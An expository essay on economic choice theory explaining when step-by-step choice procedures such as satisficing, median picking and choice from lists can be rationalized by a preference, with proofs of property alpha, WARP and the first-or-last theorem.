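# Rationalizing choice procedures: when step-by-step choice can be described by a preference

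## Choice functions, preferences and procedures

In economics, choice theory studies how a person's choices depend on the options available. In its standard model, the person has a ranking of all the options and takes the highest-ranked one on offer. Few people literally choose like this. They read down a menu until something appeals, stay with the default, or rule out whatever costs too much and pick from the rest. Economists traditionally reply that people need only behave as if they consulted a ranking, as Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) explain in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*.

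A ranking can exactly reproduce the choices made by some step-by-step procedures but not others. For still other procedures, whether one can depends on how we treat information that affected the choice, such as the order in which the options appeared.

### Choice functions and preferences

Let X be a finite set of options. A choice problem is any non-empty subset of X, and a choice function c assigns to every choice problem A exactly one of its members, c(A). For a worker looking for a job, the function specifies which job she would take from every possible set of offers, including the set of all jobs in the world. Most of these situations will never arise, so a choice function mostly describes hypothetical behaviour, and outside the laboratory an observer sees only part of it.

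A preference relation is a ranking of X that is complete (it compares any two options) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z). It is strict when no two options tie, in which case x ≻ y means that x ranks above y. The definition does not restrict what the ranking is based on. Osborne and Rubinstein mention a person who always takes whatever causes the most pain; that person also maximizes a preference relation.

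A choice function c is rationalizable if there is a preference relation under which c(A) is the unique best option in A, for every choice problem A. If the definition required only that c(A) be one of the best options, every choice function would be rationalizable by a preference that ties all the options, since every member of every set would then be best. Uniqueness also forces the preference to be strict, because each pair of options is itself a choice problem and a tied pair has no unique best member.

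Suppose someone chooses among three options, a, b and c. If she picks a from {a, b, c}, {a, b} and {a, c}, and b from {b, c}, then the ranking a ≻ b ≻ c reproduces all four choices. Suppose instead that she picks a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}. Then no ranking reproduces her choices, whatever she picks from {a, b, c}, because it would need a ≻ b, b ≻ c and c ≻ a, which transitivity rules out.

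### Property α

We can test whether a choice function is rationalizable without searching for a ranking, by checking property α. A choice function satisfies property α if, whenever B is a subset of A and c(A) belongs to B, c(B) = c(A). In other words, removing options that the chooser passed over does not change the choice. The statistician Herman Chernoff formulated the condition in 1954, and many papers call it Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives (IIA). *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) uses this name and starts from the fact that a single ordering explains every choice if and only if the condition holds.

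To show that the condition is necessary, suppose a preference relation rationalizes c, and c(A) lies in a subset B of A. Since c(A) ranks above everything else in A, it ranks above everything else in B, so c(B) = c(A).

To prove sufficiency, we construct the ranking. Let a₁ be the choice from X, let a₂ be the choice from what remains after removing a₁, and so on until all n options form a sequence a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. We rank the options in that order. For any choice problem A, let aₘ be the member of A that comes earliest in the sequence. Then A is a subset of {aₘ, aₘ₊₁, …, aₙ}, and by construction aₘ is the choice from {aₘ, aₘ₊₁, …, aₙ}. Since aₘ is in A, property α gives c(A) = aₘ, which is the highest-ranked option in A.

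In the three-option example, the person picks a from {a, b, c} and then b from {b, c}, which leaves c, so the ranking is a ≻ b ≻ c. With ten options, if α holds, ten choices from a shrinking set determine the choice from each of the 1,023 non-empty subsets. The choice from each pair fixes the order of that pair, so every rationalizable choice function corresponds to exactly one strict preference relation.

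Property α also has a procedural meaning, as Rubinstein and Salant (2008) point out in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*: splitting a choice into stages does not change the outcome. Suppose someone violates α by picking a from {a, b, c} but b from {a, b}. She ends up with a if she faces all three options at once, but with b if she must first decide whether to take c and, only after declining it, choose between a and b.

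Choices that follow a clear rule can still violate the property. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a voter who orders political candidates from left to right and always picks the median one. From candidates 1 to 5, the voter picks 3. If 1 and 2 withdraw, the voter picks 4, although 3 is still running. A ranking of the candidates cannot capture this rule, because whether a candidate is the median depends on who else is running.

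Describing the options more finely removes some violations. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses salmon over steak, then hears that the kitchen also serves snails and frog's legs, and switches to steak. The diner detests both additions, but they are a sign of a good chef. If "steak from a good kitchen" and "steak from a doubtful one" count as different options, a single ranking covers both choices. This distinction is sensible here, but if steak on one menu always counted as a different option from steak on another, no behaviour could violate α and the theory would have no content.

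One argument for α is that people who violate it can be exploited. Suppose c(A) = x and x belongs to a subset B of A, but c(B) = y. A trader gives the person x and offers, for a small fee, to swap it for another member of B. The person, choosing from B, pays and takes y. The trader then offers, for another fee, to swap y for another member of A. The person, choosing from A, pays again and is back at x. The trader can repeat this "money pump" until the victim notices. Osborne and Rubinstein leave readers to judge whether the argument is persuasive. It seems weak as a prediction about behaviour, since few people ever meet a trader who offers the right swaps in the right order.

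### How much the property rules out

Few choice functions satisfy α. With three options, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 choice functions, because each of the three pairs allows two choices and the full set allows three. Only six of these functions are rationalizable, one for each strict ranking. Two of the eight possible patterns of choice from pairs form a cycle, so the six functions with these patterns are not rationalizable, whatever is chosen from the full set. Each of the other six patterns gives a ranking, but two of the three possible choices from the full set contradict it, which rules out another twelve functions.

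With four options there are six pairs, four sets of three and one set of four, so the number of choice functions is 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736. Only 24 are rationalizable. In *Bounded rationality is rare*, Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022) gave the general formula, which multiplies the sizes of all the nonempty subsets, and computed the shares for small numbers of options.

| Options | Choice functions | Rationalizable | Share |
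|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 20,736 | 24 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 309,586,821,120 | 120 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 6 | about 1.15 × 10²⁸ | 720 | 6 × 10⁻²⁶ |

Someone whose choices satisfy α across many sets has therefore almost certainly not done so by luck. Many people do satisfy it. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, analysed two experiments that Paola Manzini ran with members of an online knitting network. In one, participants chose from all eleven sets of two or more that can be formed from four knitted dresses. Of 277 people, 195 (70.4%) made choices that fit one strict preference exactly. If all 277 had chosen at random, the expected number would have been about a third of one person. In the other experiment, which used five ponchos and sixteen sets, 169 of 336 people (50.3%) made choices that fit one strict preference exactly.

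Random choice is a weak benchmark, though. A participant who always chose one favourite dress, and picked at random when it was missing, could be inconsistent only on sets formed from the other three dresses. By the count above, she would pass one time in four. The observed 70% is well above that too, so most of these participants probably had something like a full ranking of the dresses, at least during the experiment.

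Some violations of α are also systematic. Osborne and Rubinstein report an online experiment with about 1,300 answers to each question. Asked to choose between camera A (average rating 9.1, 6 megapixels) and camera B (8.3, 9 megapixels), 52% chose B. When the list also included a third camera, worse than B on both counts, only 2% chose it, but B's share rose to 68%. Under α, anyone who picks B from the three cameras must also pick B from the two, so adding a camera cannot raise B's share. If the people answering the two questions were alike, at least 16% of them would choose A from the two cameras but B from the three, which violates α.

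### Choice correspondences and WARP

A choice function assigns one option to each choice problem, so it cannot describe a person who chooses different options from the same set on different occasions. A choice correspondence C can, because it assigns to every choice problem A a non-empty subset C(A). Rubinstein and Salant interpret C(A) as the set of all options the person chooses from A under some circumstances, where the circumstances are not part of the model. The correspondence is rationalizable if there is a preference relation such that, for every A, C(A) is the set of all the best options in A.

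Ties are now allowed, and they no longer make the definition trivial. Because C(A) must contain every best option, total indifference rationalizes only the correspondence with C(A) = A for every A.

The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference (WARP) does for correspondences what α does for functions. Suppose a and b both belong to two sets A and B, with a in C(A) and b in C(B). WARP then requires a to be in C(B) as well. The idea is that choosing a when b is available shows that a is at least as good as b, so a must also be chosen from any set that contains it and from which b is chosen. A correspondence with C({a, b}) = {a, b} and C({a, b, c}) = {a} violates the axiom, because b is chosen from {a, b} when a is available, but only a is chosen from {a, b, c}.

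A correspondence is rationalizable if and only if it satisfies WARP. A rationalizable correspondence satisfies WARP by the argument above. For the converse, we call x at least as good as y when x is in C({x, y}). This relation is complete because C({x, y}) is never empty.

To show transitivity, suppose x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z. The set C({x, y, z}) is nonempty. If it contains z, then by WARP it also contains y, and if it contains y, then by WARP it also contains x. So it contains x in every case. Applying WARP to {x, y, z} and {x, z} then shows that x is in C({x, z}), so x is at least as good as z.

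The last step is to show that C(A) is exactly the set of best options in A. If x is in C(A) and y is any other member of A, then C({x, y}) contains x or y, and if it contains y, WARP implies that it also contains x. So every member of C(A) is a best option in A. Conversely, let x be a best option in A and take any y in C(A). Then x is in C({x, y}), so WARP implies that x is in C(A).

When every C(A) has a single member, WARP and α are equivalent. To show that α implies WARP, suppose a is the choice from A, b is the choice from B, and both options belong to both sets. Then α makes each of them the choice from the intersection of A and B, so a = b. Conversely, suppose WARP holds and the choice from a set also belongs to a smaller subset. WARP requires the choice from the subset to be a choice from the larger set too. Since the larger set has only one choice, the two choices are the same, as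 α requires.

### Procedures and frames

These definitions leave out how the person arrives at the choice. An employer who has one post to fill and interviews candidates one after another might hire the first who is good enough, which economists call satisficing. Or she might interview and grade everyone, then hire the one with the highest grade, choosing whoever she interviewed first if there is a tie. Both are choice procedures, which are step-by-step methods that end in a choice. Their input is a list, meaning the candidates in the order she meets them, and not just the set of candidates.

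Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, built a general model for such cases by adding a frame to the choice problem. A frame is observable information that affects the choice although it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Examples are the interview order, the option an online retailer marks as the default, and the time a person has before a deadline. An extended choice function assigns an option c(A, f) to every pair of a choice problem A and a frame f.

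Not everything that accompanies a set of options is a frame in this sense. Salant and Rubinstein give the example of a matchmaker who must pick a man from a set A for a particular woman f. Which man is suitable depends on the woman, so a choice that varies with f shows no framing effect. Whether interview order is a frame depends on how the order was set. If a recruitment agency sends its strongest candidates first, an early slot is evidence of quality and the employer has good reason to use it. If the order is alphabetical, the employer learns nothing about quality from it, and its influence on who gets the job is a framing effect.

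To ask whether a preference relation describes the employer's choices, we have to convert choices from pairs (A, f) back into choices from sets. There are two ways to do this.

One option is to fix a single ordering of all potential candidates, such as alphabetical order, and have her interview every set of applicants in that order. With f constant, c(A, f) depends only on A, so it is an ordinary choice function, the choice function for a fixed frame. The test for whether a preference can describe it is then property α.

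The other is to collect her choices over all orders. For each set A, gather every candidate whom she would hire under at least one order. The result is the induced choice correspondence,

C(A) = {x : c(A, f) = x for some frame f},

and the test for a preference is WARP.

The example of the employer who grades candidates shows how the results differ. Suppose the employer would give Adams and Baker the top grade and Clark a lower one, and breaks ties by choosing whoever was interviewed first.

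| Applicants | Hired, order Adams–Baker–Clark | Hired, order Baker–Adams–Clark | Collected over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, Baker, Clark | Adams | Baker | Adams, Baker |
| Adams, Baker | Adams | Baker | Adams, Baker |
| Adams, Clark | Adams | Adams | Adams |
| Baker, Clark | Baker | Baker | Baker |

Her choices fit the ranking Adams ≻ Baker ≻ Clark under the alphabetical order and Baker ≻ Adams ≻ Clark when Baker comes first. Her choices collected over all orders satisfy WARP, and the preference that rationalizes them has Adams and Baker tied above Clark. Here this preference agrees with her grades, while each fixed order adds a strict ranking of Adams and Baker that comes only from the timetable. That ranking is a behavioural preference, which reproduces what she does but need not match her mental preference, her own attitude to the candidates.

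Fixing the order is appropriate when the observer knows that the firm always interviews alphabetically, and collecting is appropriate when the observer sees who applied and who was appointed but not the order of the interviews. In *A model of choice from lists*, Rubinstein and Salant (2006) give the example of a student choosing a graduate school. An outsider may know which schools made offers but not the order in which the student considered them.

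Fixing the order and collecting choices over all orders can also give different answers about whether a preference rationalizes the choices. Suppose the employer hires whoever comes in the middle of the interview order, taking the earlier of the two middle candidates when the number is even. With a fixed order this is the median voter's rule again, so α fails and no preference relation describes her choices. If we collect her choices over all orders, however, every applicant in every set is hired under some order, so C(A) = A for every set A. This correspondence satisfies WARP, and total indifference rationalizes it. Conversely, each order can yield a rationalizable choice function while the collected choices violate WARP, because the employer can rank applicants differently under different orders.

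## Satisficing and other procedures with a fixed order

If an employer always interviews in alphabetical order and hires the first candidate who is good enough, her choices satisfy property α, although she never compares one candidate with another. Some equally simple rules with a fixed order violate property α.

### Simon's house seller

The idea of satisficing goes back to *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), by the political scientist and economist Herbert Simon. He saw no evidence that people making complex choices attach a value to every possible outcome and rank all the outcomes consistently, as standard theory requires. He proposed that people divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and look for an option that leads to a satisfactory one. For example, someone selling a house might consider any offer above $15,000 satisfactory and anything less unsatisfactory.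 The dividing line is called the aspiration level, a term from psychology.

One objection is that any seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon replied, in part, that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or reject each before the next comes in. He suggested that when people examine options in sequence, we can take their choice to be the first satisfactory one. This gives a definite prediction only if we know the sequence. Buyers turn up in an order the seller does not control. A chess player who finds a forced mate also stops looking, but no theory predicts which of several mates he will find first.

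Simon had no fixed rule for a search in which nothing is satisfactory. He expected the aspiration level to fall, or the search to widen, until an option was satisfactory. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) point out in *Simon's bounded rationality* that his basic procedures are too general to guarantee that a solution exists or is unique. A choice function must select exactly one option from every set, so Osborne and Rubinstein add the rule that the person takes the last option if none is satisfactory. This rule is suitable, for example, when an employer has already sent the earlier candidates away.

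Their definition uses a valuation function v that assigns a number v(x) to every option x in X, a number v* called the aspiration level, and an ordering O of X. The satisficer goes through the members of a choice problem A in the order O and takes the first option a with v(a) ≥ v*. If A contains no such option, she takes the last member of A in that order. The same v, v* and O apply to every choice problem.

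### A ranking that reproduces satisficing

Every satisficing choice function is rationalizable. In the ranking that rationalizes it, all the satisfactory options come first, in the order O, followed by all the unsatisfactory ones, in the reverse of O. If a choice problem A contains a satisfactory option, its highest-ranked member is the satisfactory option that comes earliest in O, which is where the satisficer stops. If A contains none, its highest-ranked member is the option that comes latest in O, which the satisficer is left with after rejecting all the others.

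The result holds because whether an option ends the search depends only on that option. When a candidate whom the employer passed over drops out, the remaining candidates are as satisfactory as before and stay in the same order.

In Osborne and Rubinstein's example, X = {a, b, c, d}, O is alphabetical order, v* = 0, and the values are v(a) = −1, v(b) = −2, v(c) = 1 and v(d) = 3. The satisfactory options, c and d, come first in the ranking, in alphabetical order. The unsatisfactory options, a and b, follow in reverse alphabetical order, so the whole ranking is c ≻ d ≻ b ≻ a.

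| Available | Search in alphabetical order | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | rejects a and b, stops at c | c |
| a, b, d | rejects a and b, stops at d | d |
| c, d | stops at c | c |
| a, b | rejects a, then has only b left | b |

This ranking reverses v within both groups. It puts c above d although v(d) > v(c), and b above a although v(a) > v(b). The reversal occurs because she considers the options in alphabetical order. If she went through them in reverse alphabetical order, she would meet d before c, and from a and b she would end up with a. Her ranking would then be d ≻ c ≻ a ≻ b, the same order as v, although her opinion of the options hasn't changed. For this reason, *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2011) uses satisficing as one of two test cases for how to recover a person's underlying preferences.

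The lower part of the ranking also depends on what the chooser does when no option is satisfactory. *Search and Satisficing* (Dean 2017) describes a car buyer who checks each car on the lot against a list of requirements and buys the first that meets them all. If none does, he goes back and buys the best one. His choices are rationalizable too. The satisfactory options still come first, in the order O, but the unsatisfactory ones now follow in order of value, with O breaking any ties. In the four-option example, the ranking is c ≻ d ≻ a ≻ b.

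An observer who sees only final choices, and does not know the search order, cannot tell a satisficer from someone who maximizes a preference. The choices that maximize any strict ranking could also come from a satisficer who finds every option satisfactory and searches in the order of that ranking. Satisficing in a fixed order therefore makes the same predictions as utility maximization, as Dean notes.

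If the observer does know the order, satisficing predicts more. Under the take-the-last rule, a satisfactory option beats every later option, and an unsatisfactory one loses to every later option. With four options, the ranking therefore depends only on whether each of the first three is satisfactory, so only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 24 strict rankings are possible. For example, a satisficer who searches alphabetically cannot produce the ranking b ≻ a ≻ c ≻ d, because a loses to b but beats c.

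So far, satisficing has meant searching through a sequence. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, instead models the satisficer as someone who does not fully perceive her own preferences. He gets this model by weakening the requirement that choices stay consistent when the set of options shrinks, so his satisficer can violate α. Sequential satisficing belongs to a wider class of procedures that Rubinstein and Salant characterize by a single axiom on choice from lists.

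### When the order or the aspiration level changes

The proof requires the same order in every choice problem. Suppose p and q are satisfactory and r is not. A website lists any two of these products in the order p, q, r but lists all three in the order r, q, p, perhaps because it sorts short lists by name and longer ones by price. From all three, a satisficer rejects r and takes q. From p and q alone, she takes p, which comes first. But α requires her to choose q from the pair because she chose it from the triple, so no preference relation reproduces both choices.

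If the order may change freely from set to set, satisficing is compatible with any choices, because we can always suppose that every option is satisfactory and that the chosen one came first. Dean concludes that testing the model takes richer data than final choices, and describes an experiment that collected such data. The options were sums written out in words, such as "four plus eight minus four", and each was worth its total. Participants had up to two minutes to pick from 10, 20 or 40 sums and could change their selection as often as they liked. The computer recorded the choice at a random moment, so participants had reason to keep the best sum found so far selected at all times. Their changes of selection therefore showed how the search progressed, and the point at which they stopped gave an estimate of their aspiration level.

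For the simpler sums, the estimated level was 9.54 with 10 options, 11.18 with 20 and 15.54 with 40. This is not what an ideal searcher would do. Suppose that looking at another option costs k, that f is the probability density of its value u, and that the searcher can always go back to an earlier option. Dean shows that the best policy is to stop at the first option worth more than u*, where

k = ∫ (u − u*) f(u) du, with the integral running from u* to infinity.

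The right-hand side is the expected gain from one more look when the best option so far is worth u*. The number of options does not appear in the equation, so an ideal searcher has the same aspiration level for small and large sets.

An aspiration level that rises with the size of the set can lead to choices that violate α, even if the order stays the same. Suppose someone with the estimated levels always meets x before y, and values x at 10, y at 16 and everything else below 9. She stops at x in a set of 10 options that includes both, but passes over x and takes y in a set of 40 that contains those 10.

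Simon's house seller has a similar problem, because he adjusts his acceptance price as the offers come in. Suppose he wants at least $18,000 from the first buyer, $16,000 from the second and $14,000 from the third. Ames, Burke and Cole always call in that order, and they offer $13,000, $17,000 and $16,000. The seller turns Ames down and sells to Burke. If Ames is absent, Burke calls first and falls short of $18,000, so the seller turns Burke down and sells to Cole, whose $16,000 is enough for a second offer. He chooses Burke when all three buyers are available but Cole when only Burke and Cole are, which violates α. The theorem about satisficing therefore covers a narrower procedure than the one Simon had in mind.

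### Rules that fail with a fixed order

In an exercise, Osborne and Rubinstein describe an employer who interviews candidates alphabetically until one is worse than the candidate before, and then hires that earlier candidate. Suppose Adams rates 7, Baker 5 and Clark 9. She interviews Adams, then Baker, and hires Adams. If Baker withdraws, she interviews Adams, then Clark, and hires Clark. Adams was her choice from all three and is still available, so α fails. The rule closely resembles satisficing, except that Baker ends the search only because he comes right after someone better.

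The median voter also has a fixed left-to-right order in mind, but he still violates α. He uses the order to count the candidates on each side of a given one, and those counts change whenever another candidate withdraws.

A person who always consults a complete and transitive ranking can still violate α if she always takes the second-best option. Suppose she ranks x, y, z from best to worst. From all three she takes y, but from y and z she takes z, since y is now the best. Kalai and colleagues mention two examples of this behavior. In one, from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest at a college tea party always takes the second-largest slice of cake. In the other, from Daniel McFadden, a restaurant customer orders the second-cheapest wine. If the wines cost $20, $25 and $40, he orders the $25 bottle, but if the $20 bottle has sold out, he orders the $40 one.

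People can have sensible reasons to forgo the single best item. Lahiri (2000), in *Axiomatic Analysis of Choosing The Second Best*, mentions politeness and altruism. McFadden's customer may think that the cheapest wine on a list is undrinkable. If so, he is objecting to its quality, which a list of prices doesn't include.

### Describing the options differently

One response to such violations is to change what counts as an option. Osborne and Rubinstein replace the median voter's candidates with positions: median, one left of the median, one right of the median, and so on. Picking 3 from candidates 1 to 5 is then a choice among five positions, and picking 4 from candidates 3 to 5 is a choice among three. The ranking

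median ≻ one left of median ≻ one right of median ≻ …

reproduces both choices. Only the top of this ranking has any basis in what he does. Every set has a median, so he never has to choose among the other positions, and we could put them in any order.

For Luce and Raiffa's diner, who switches from salmon to steak on hearing that the kitchen also serves snails and frog's legs, it is enough to split one dish in two. The ranking is

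high quality steak ≻ salmon ≻ low quality steak ≻ snails ≻ frog's legs.

Salmon sits between the steak he expects at first and the steak he expects once he has heard about the extra dishes.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, contrast the diner with another of Sen's characters, a party guest who takes a pear if the fruit tray holds several pears and one apple, but takes an apple if there are two apples. The diner cares about the quality of his steak. He could explain that concern without mentioning the menu, which he uses only for information. The guest cares about not taking the last fruit of its kind, and which fruit that is depends on what else is on the tray.

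The two explanations make different predictions. If the snails and frog's legs sell out before the diner orders, his only options are again salmon and steak, but he should still choose the steak because he knows that the chef is good. If someone else takes one of the two apples, the guest should go back to choosing a pear.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues turn this kind of repair into a general method. For each option x, the modeller sorts the sets containing x into classes, putting two sets in the same class if the chooser sees no relevant difference between taking x from one and taking it from the other. Each new option is x paired with one of these classes. The diner's steak has two classes, menus with a sign of a good chef and menus without one. For the median voter, candidate 3 as the median is a different option from candidate 3 in any other position. Redescription can remove violations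 of α, and choices that satisfied α before redescription still satisfy it afterwards.

At its limit, the method puts every set in a class of its own, so steak from one menu is never the same option as steak from another. Each option then occurs in exactly one choice problem, which makes a ranking easy to find. With four original options, the 15 non-empty sets yield 32 pairs of an option and a set. A ranking that places the 15 pairs the person chooses above the 17 she does not will reproduce her behaviour, whichever of the 20,736 possible choice functions she has. This version of the method makes no predictions, because it is compatible with any behaviour. Giarlotta and Petralia make the general point that theories which permit too much are useless for experiments.

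The diner's single distinction weakens the theory far less. Suppose steak counts as high quality whenever snails or frog's legs are on the menu, and as low quality otherwise. Of the 20,736 choice functions on the four dishes, a ranking can then reproduce 44, compared with 24 if all steak is the same. The choice between salmon and steak alone becomes independent of the rest, which gives two possibilities. The other sets allow 22 patterns rather than 24, because a diner who prefers both snails and frog's legs to salmon and good steak never reveals how he ranks the latter two. The redescribed theory still excludes more than 99.7% of the possible choice functions.

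Bossert and Suzumura, whose work Bhattacharyya and colleagues discuss, do not redescribe the options but treat any option that a social norm forbids as unavailable. If politeness forbids the largest slice of cake, Sen's tea-party guest takes the largest slice that remains, and a ranking by size explains her choices. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break norms. Someone who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years may take the last mango from the tray, although he would leave the last pear. A preference over redescribed options can account for both his manners and his craving, but treating the last mango as unavailable rules out the choice he makes.

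An observer cannot tell from choices alone how much to include in the description of the options. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can determine whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Redescribing the options does not remove this need because, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out, a modeller has to know about the norm against taking the last apple before she can write it into the options. An observed violation of α therefore refutes only the joint hypothesis that the options as listed capture what the person cares about and that the person's choices are coherent given those concerns. An observer can always maintain that the choices are coherent by giving up the assumption that the options were described correctly.

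Kalai and colleagues accept Sen's point and add that a motive missing from the description belongs there whether or not the choices violate α. This is useful because the motive then needs evidence other than the violation itself. If McFadden's customer avoids the cheapest wine because he thinks it undrinkable, he should order it once he has tried it and liked it. If he still orders the second-cheapest, wine quality was the wrong thing to add to the description.

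## Choosing from lists: the axioms that yield a preference

A satisficer satisfies property α whether she always searches in alphabetical order or always in reverse alphabetical order, but the ranking that reproduces her choices differs between the two. Rubinstein and Salant studied choice from lists and identified exactly which other procedures yield a ranking under every fixed order.

### Two axioms

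A choice function from lists, D, assigns to every list one of the options on it. The lists (Adams, Baker) and (Baker, Adams) contain the same people, but D may choose Adams from one and Baker from the other. A list can also be the order in which options come to mind. Rubinstein and Salant mention a researcher who considers journals in this way when deciding where to submit an article.

Three options can form six lists of two and six lists of three, so there are 2⁶ × 3⁶ = 46,656 choice functions from lists, compared with 24 on sets. Most of the choice functions from lists follow no recognizable rule. Rubinstein and Salant consider two conditions that a systematic chooser might meet.

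Partition Independence (PI) concerns cutting a list into parts. For any two lists L₁ and L₂ with no option in common, it requires

D(L₁ followed by L₂) = D(D(L₁), D(L₂)).

Suppose an employer interviews three candidates in the morning and two in the afternoon. She could choose from the full list of five, or she could pick the best candidate from each session and then choose between those two, considering the morning's candidate first. Under PI, she hires the same person either way.

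If we keep cutting a list, we can reduce any choice from it to comparisons between two options. To find the choice from (a, b, c, d), we compare a with b, then the winner with c, then that winner with d. So the choices from two-item lists determine all the others. With ten options, there are 90 two-item lists and 9,864,100 lists in all.

List Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives (LIIA) requires that if we delete an unchosen option from a list and keep the rest in the same order, D still chooses the same option. This is the list version of property α.

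Someone who uses the first item as a point of reference can violate LIIA. Suppose a tourist always picks the town farthest from the first one on her list. Her list has three towns along one road, at kilometres 0, 10 and 4, in that order. She picks the town at kilometre 10. If we delete the town at kilometre 0, the town at kilometre 10 becomes her point of reference, and she picks the one at kilometre 4.

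### Why the axioms are equivalent

A choice function from lists satisfies PI if and only if it satisfies LIIA.

To derive PI from LIIA, let L be L₁ followed by L₂, and suppose that D chooses a from L, where a is in L₂. No member of L₁ is chosen, so we can delete them one at a time, and LIIA gives D(L₂) = a. If we instead delete everything from L except D(L₁) and a, LIIA gives D(D(L₁), a) = a. Since a = D(L₂), this is what PI requires. If a is in L₁, the same argument works with the two parts exchanged.

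To derive LIIA from PI, suppose D chooses x from a list and we want to delete a later element y. Let P be the part of the list before y and Q the part after it, so x is in P.

- If we cut the list just before y, PI makes x the result of comparing D(P) with the choice from the rest. Since x is in P, it follows that D(P) = x.
- If we cut just after y, PI makes x the result of comparing the choice from the left part, which must be x, with D(Q). So D(x, D(Q)) = x.

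The shortened list is P followed by Q, and by PI the choice from it is D(D(P), D(Q)) = D(x, D(Q)) = x. If y was the last item, Q is empty and the shortened list is P, from which D chooses x. The proof is symmetric when y comes before x.

PI is a version for lists of a condition called path independence. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, gave several axiomatizations of path independence for choices from finite sets and related them to standard conditions for rational choice. For a choice correspondence C, we can write it as

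C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B)).

In other words, if we split a set in any way, choose from each part and then choose from the winners, we get the same result as choosing from the whole set. When C always selects a single option, this condition is equivalent to property α and therefore to maximizing a strict preference.

When C can select several options, path independence is weaker than WARP. Suppose a traveller finds hotel x clearly better than hotel z but cannot compare hotel y with either. Let C select every hotel unless another available hotel is clearly better. Then C({x, y, z}) = {x, y} and C({y, z}) = {y, z}. C is path independent because x eliminates z whenever the two are compared, however we split the set. But C violates WARP, which requires z to be chosen from {x, y, z} because y is chosen from that set and z is chosen from {y, z}.

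PI also differs from Plott's condition in allowing only cuts between neighbours. We can separate Adams from Baker and Clark in the list (Adams, Baker, Clark), or Adams and Baker from Clark, but we cannot take out Baker and compare the other two first. The order can therefore still matter under PI. Suppose an online shop spreads its products over several pages, and a shopper notes her favourite from each page before choosing among the favourites. If she satisfies PI, the shop cannot influence her purchase by moving the page breaks, though it may still do so by rearranging the products.

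### The first-or-last theorem

Rubinstein and Salant's main theorem shows that under PI, the order of a list can only break ties. D satisfies PI if and only if a preference relation ≽ on X, together with a label of "first" or "last" for each indifference class (a set of options tied with one another), describes its choices in the following way. D chooses the best option on each list under ≽. If several options tie for best, D chooses the first or the last of them on the list, according to the label of their class.

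Every class has the label "first" in the example of the employer who grades every candidate and breaks ties in favour of whoever she interviewed first. The labels can also differ from class to class. Rubinstein and Salant describe satisficing this way, with a top class of satisfactory options labelled "first" and a bottom class of unsatisfactory options labelled "last".

The theorem rules out other ways of using the order to break ties. An employer cannot, for example, hire the middle top-graded candidate, or hire the first when there are two and the last when there are three.

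Every such function satisfies LIIA, and therefore PI. If we delete an option that D did not choose, the chosen option is still on the list, so the best class is still the same. The chosen option is also still the first, or the last, member of that class on the list.

The proof in the other direction constructs the preference from two-item lists. For any two options a and b, there are four possibilities.

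| Choice from (a, b) | Choice from (b, a) | Relation between a and b |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | a ≻ b |
| b | b | b ≻ a |
| a | b | tied, first wins |
| b | a | tied, last wins |

We must show that these relations together form a complete and transitive ranking. The ranking is complete because the table covers every case. Transitivity follows from applying the axioms to lists of three.

Suppose a ≻ b and b ≻ c. By PI, D(a, b, c) = D(a, D(b, c)) = D(a, b) = a. Deleting b gives D(a, c) = a by LIIA. In the opposite order, D(c, b, a) = D(D(c, b), a) = D(b, a) = a, and deleting b gives D(c, a) = a. Since a is chosen in both orders, a ≻ c.

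Next suppose a ties with b, b ties with c, and the first option listed wins both ties. Then D(a, b, c) = D(a, D(b, c)) = D(a, b) = a, and deleting b gives D(a, c) = a. By the same reasoning D(c, b, a) = c, so D(c, a) = c. Hence a and c also tie, and the first option listed wins. The argument is similar when the last option wins the ties.

Transitivity also holds when a strict preference is combined with a tie. Suppose a ≻ b, and b ties with c, so that whichever of b and c is listed first is chosen. From (a, b, c) the choice is D(a, D(b, c)) = D(a, b) = a, and deleting b gives D(a, c) = a. From (b, c, a) the choice is D(D(b, c), a) = D(b, a) = a, and deleting b gives D(c, a) = a. So a ≻ c. The remaining combinations follow in the same way, each from a suitable list of three.

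It remains to show that one class cannot contain both kinds of tie. Suppose that between a and b the first wins, while between b and c the last wins. Then whatever D chooses from (a, c) leads to a contradiction:

- If D(a, c) = a, consider the list (b, a, c). Cutting after a gives D(D(b, a), c) = D(b, c) = c. Cutting after b gives D(b, D(a, c)) = D(b, a) = b.
- If D(a, c) = c, consider the list (a, c, b). Cutting after a gives D(a, D(c, b)) = D(a, b) = a. Cutting after c gives D(D(a, c), b) = D(c, b) = b.

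In both cases PI requires the two results to be the same, but they differ. Every class with at least two members therefore has exactly one label.

We can now check a list of any length. Let x be D's choice from a list L. If we delete everything except x and one other option y, D still chooses x, so y cannot rank strictly above x. Hence x is one of the best options on the list. Suppose the class of x has the label "first" and another member y of the class came before x. Then D would choose y from (y, x), but we just saw that it chooses x. So x is the first member of its class on the list. By the same reasoning, if the label is "last", x is the last member.

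D's choices from two-item lists determine the preference and the label of every class with more than one member, so these are the same in every representation of D. The label of a class with a single member can vary because it has no effect on any choice.

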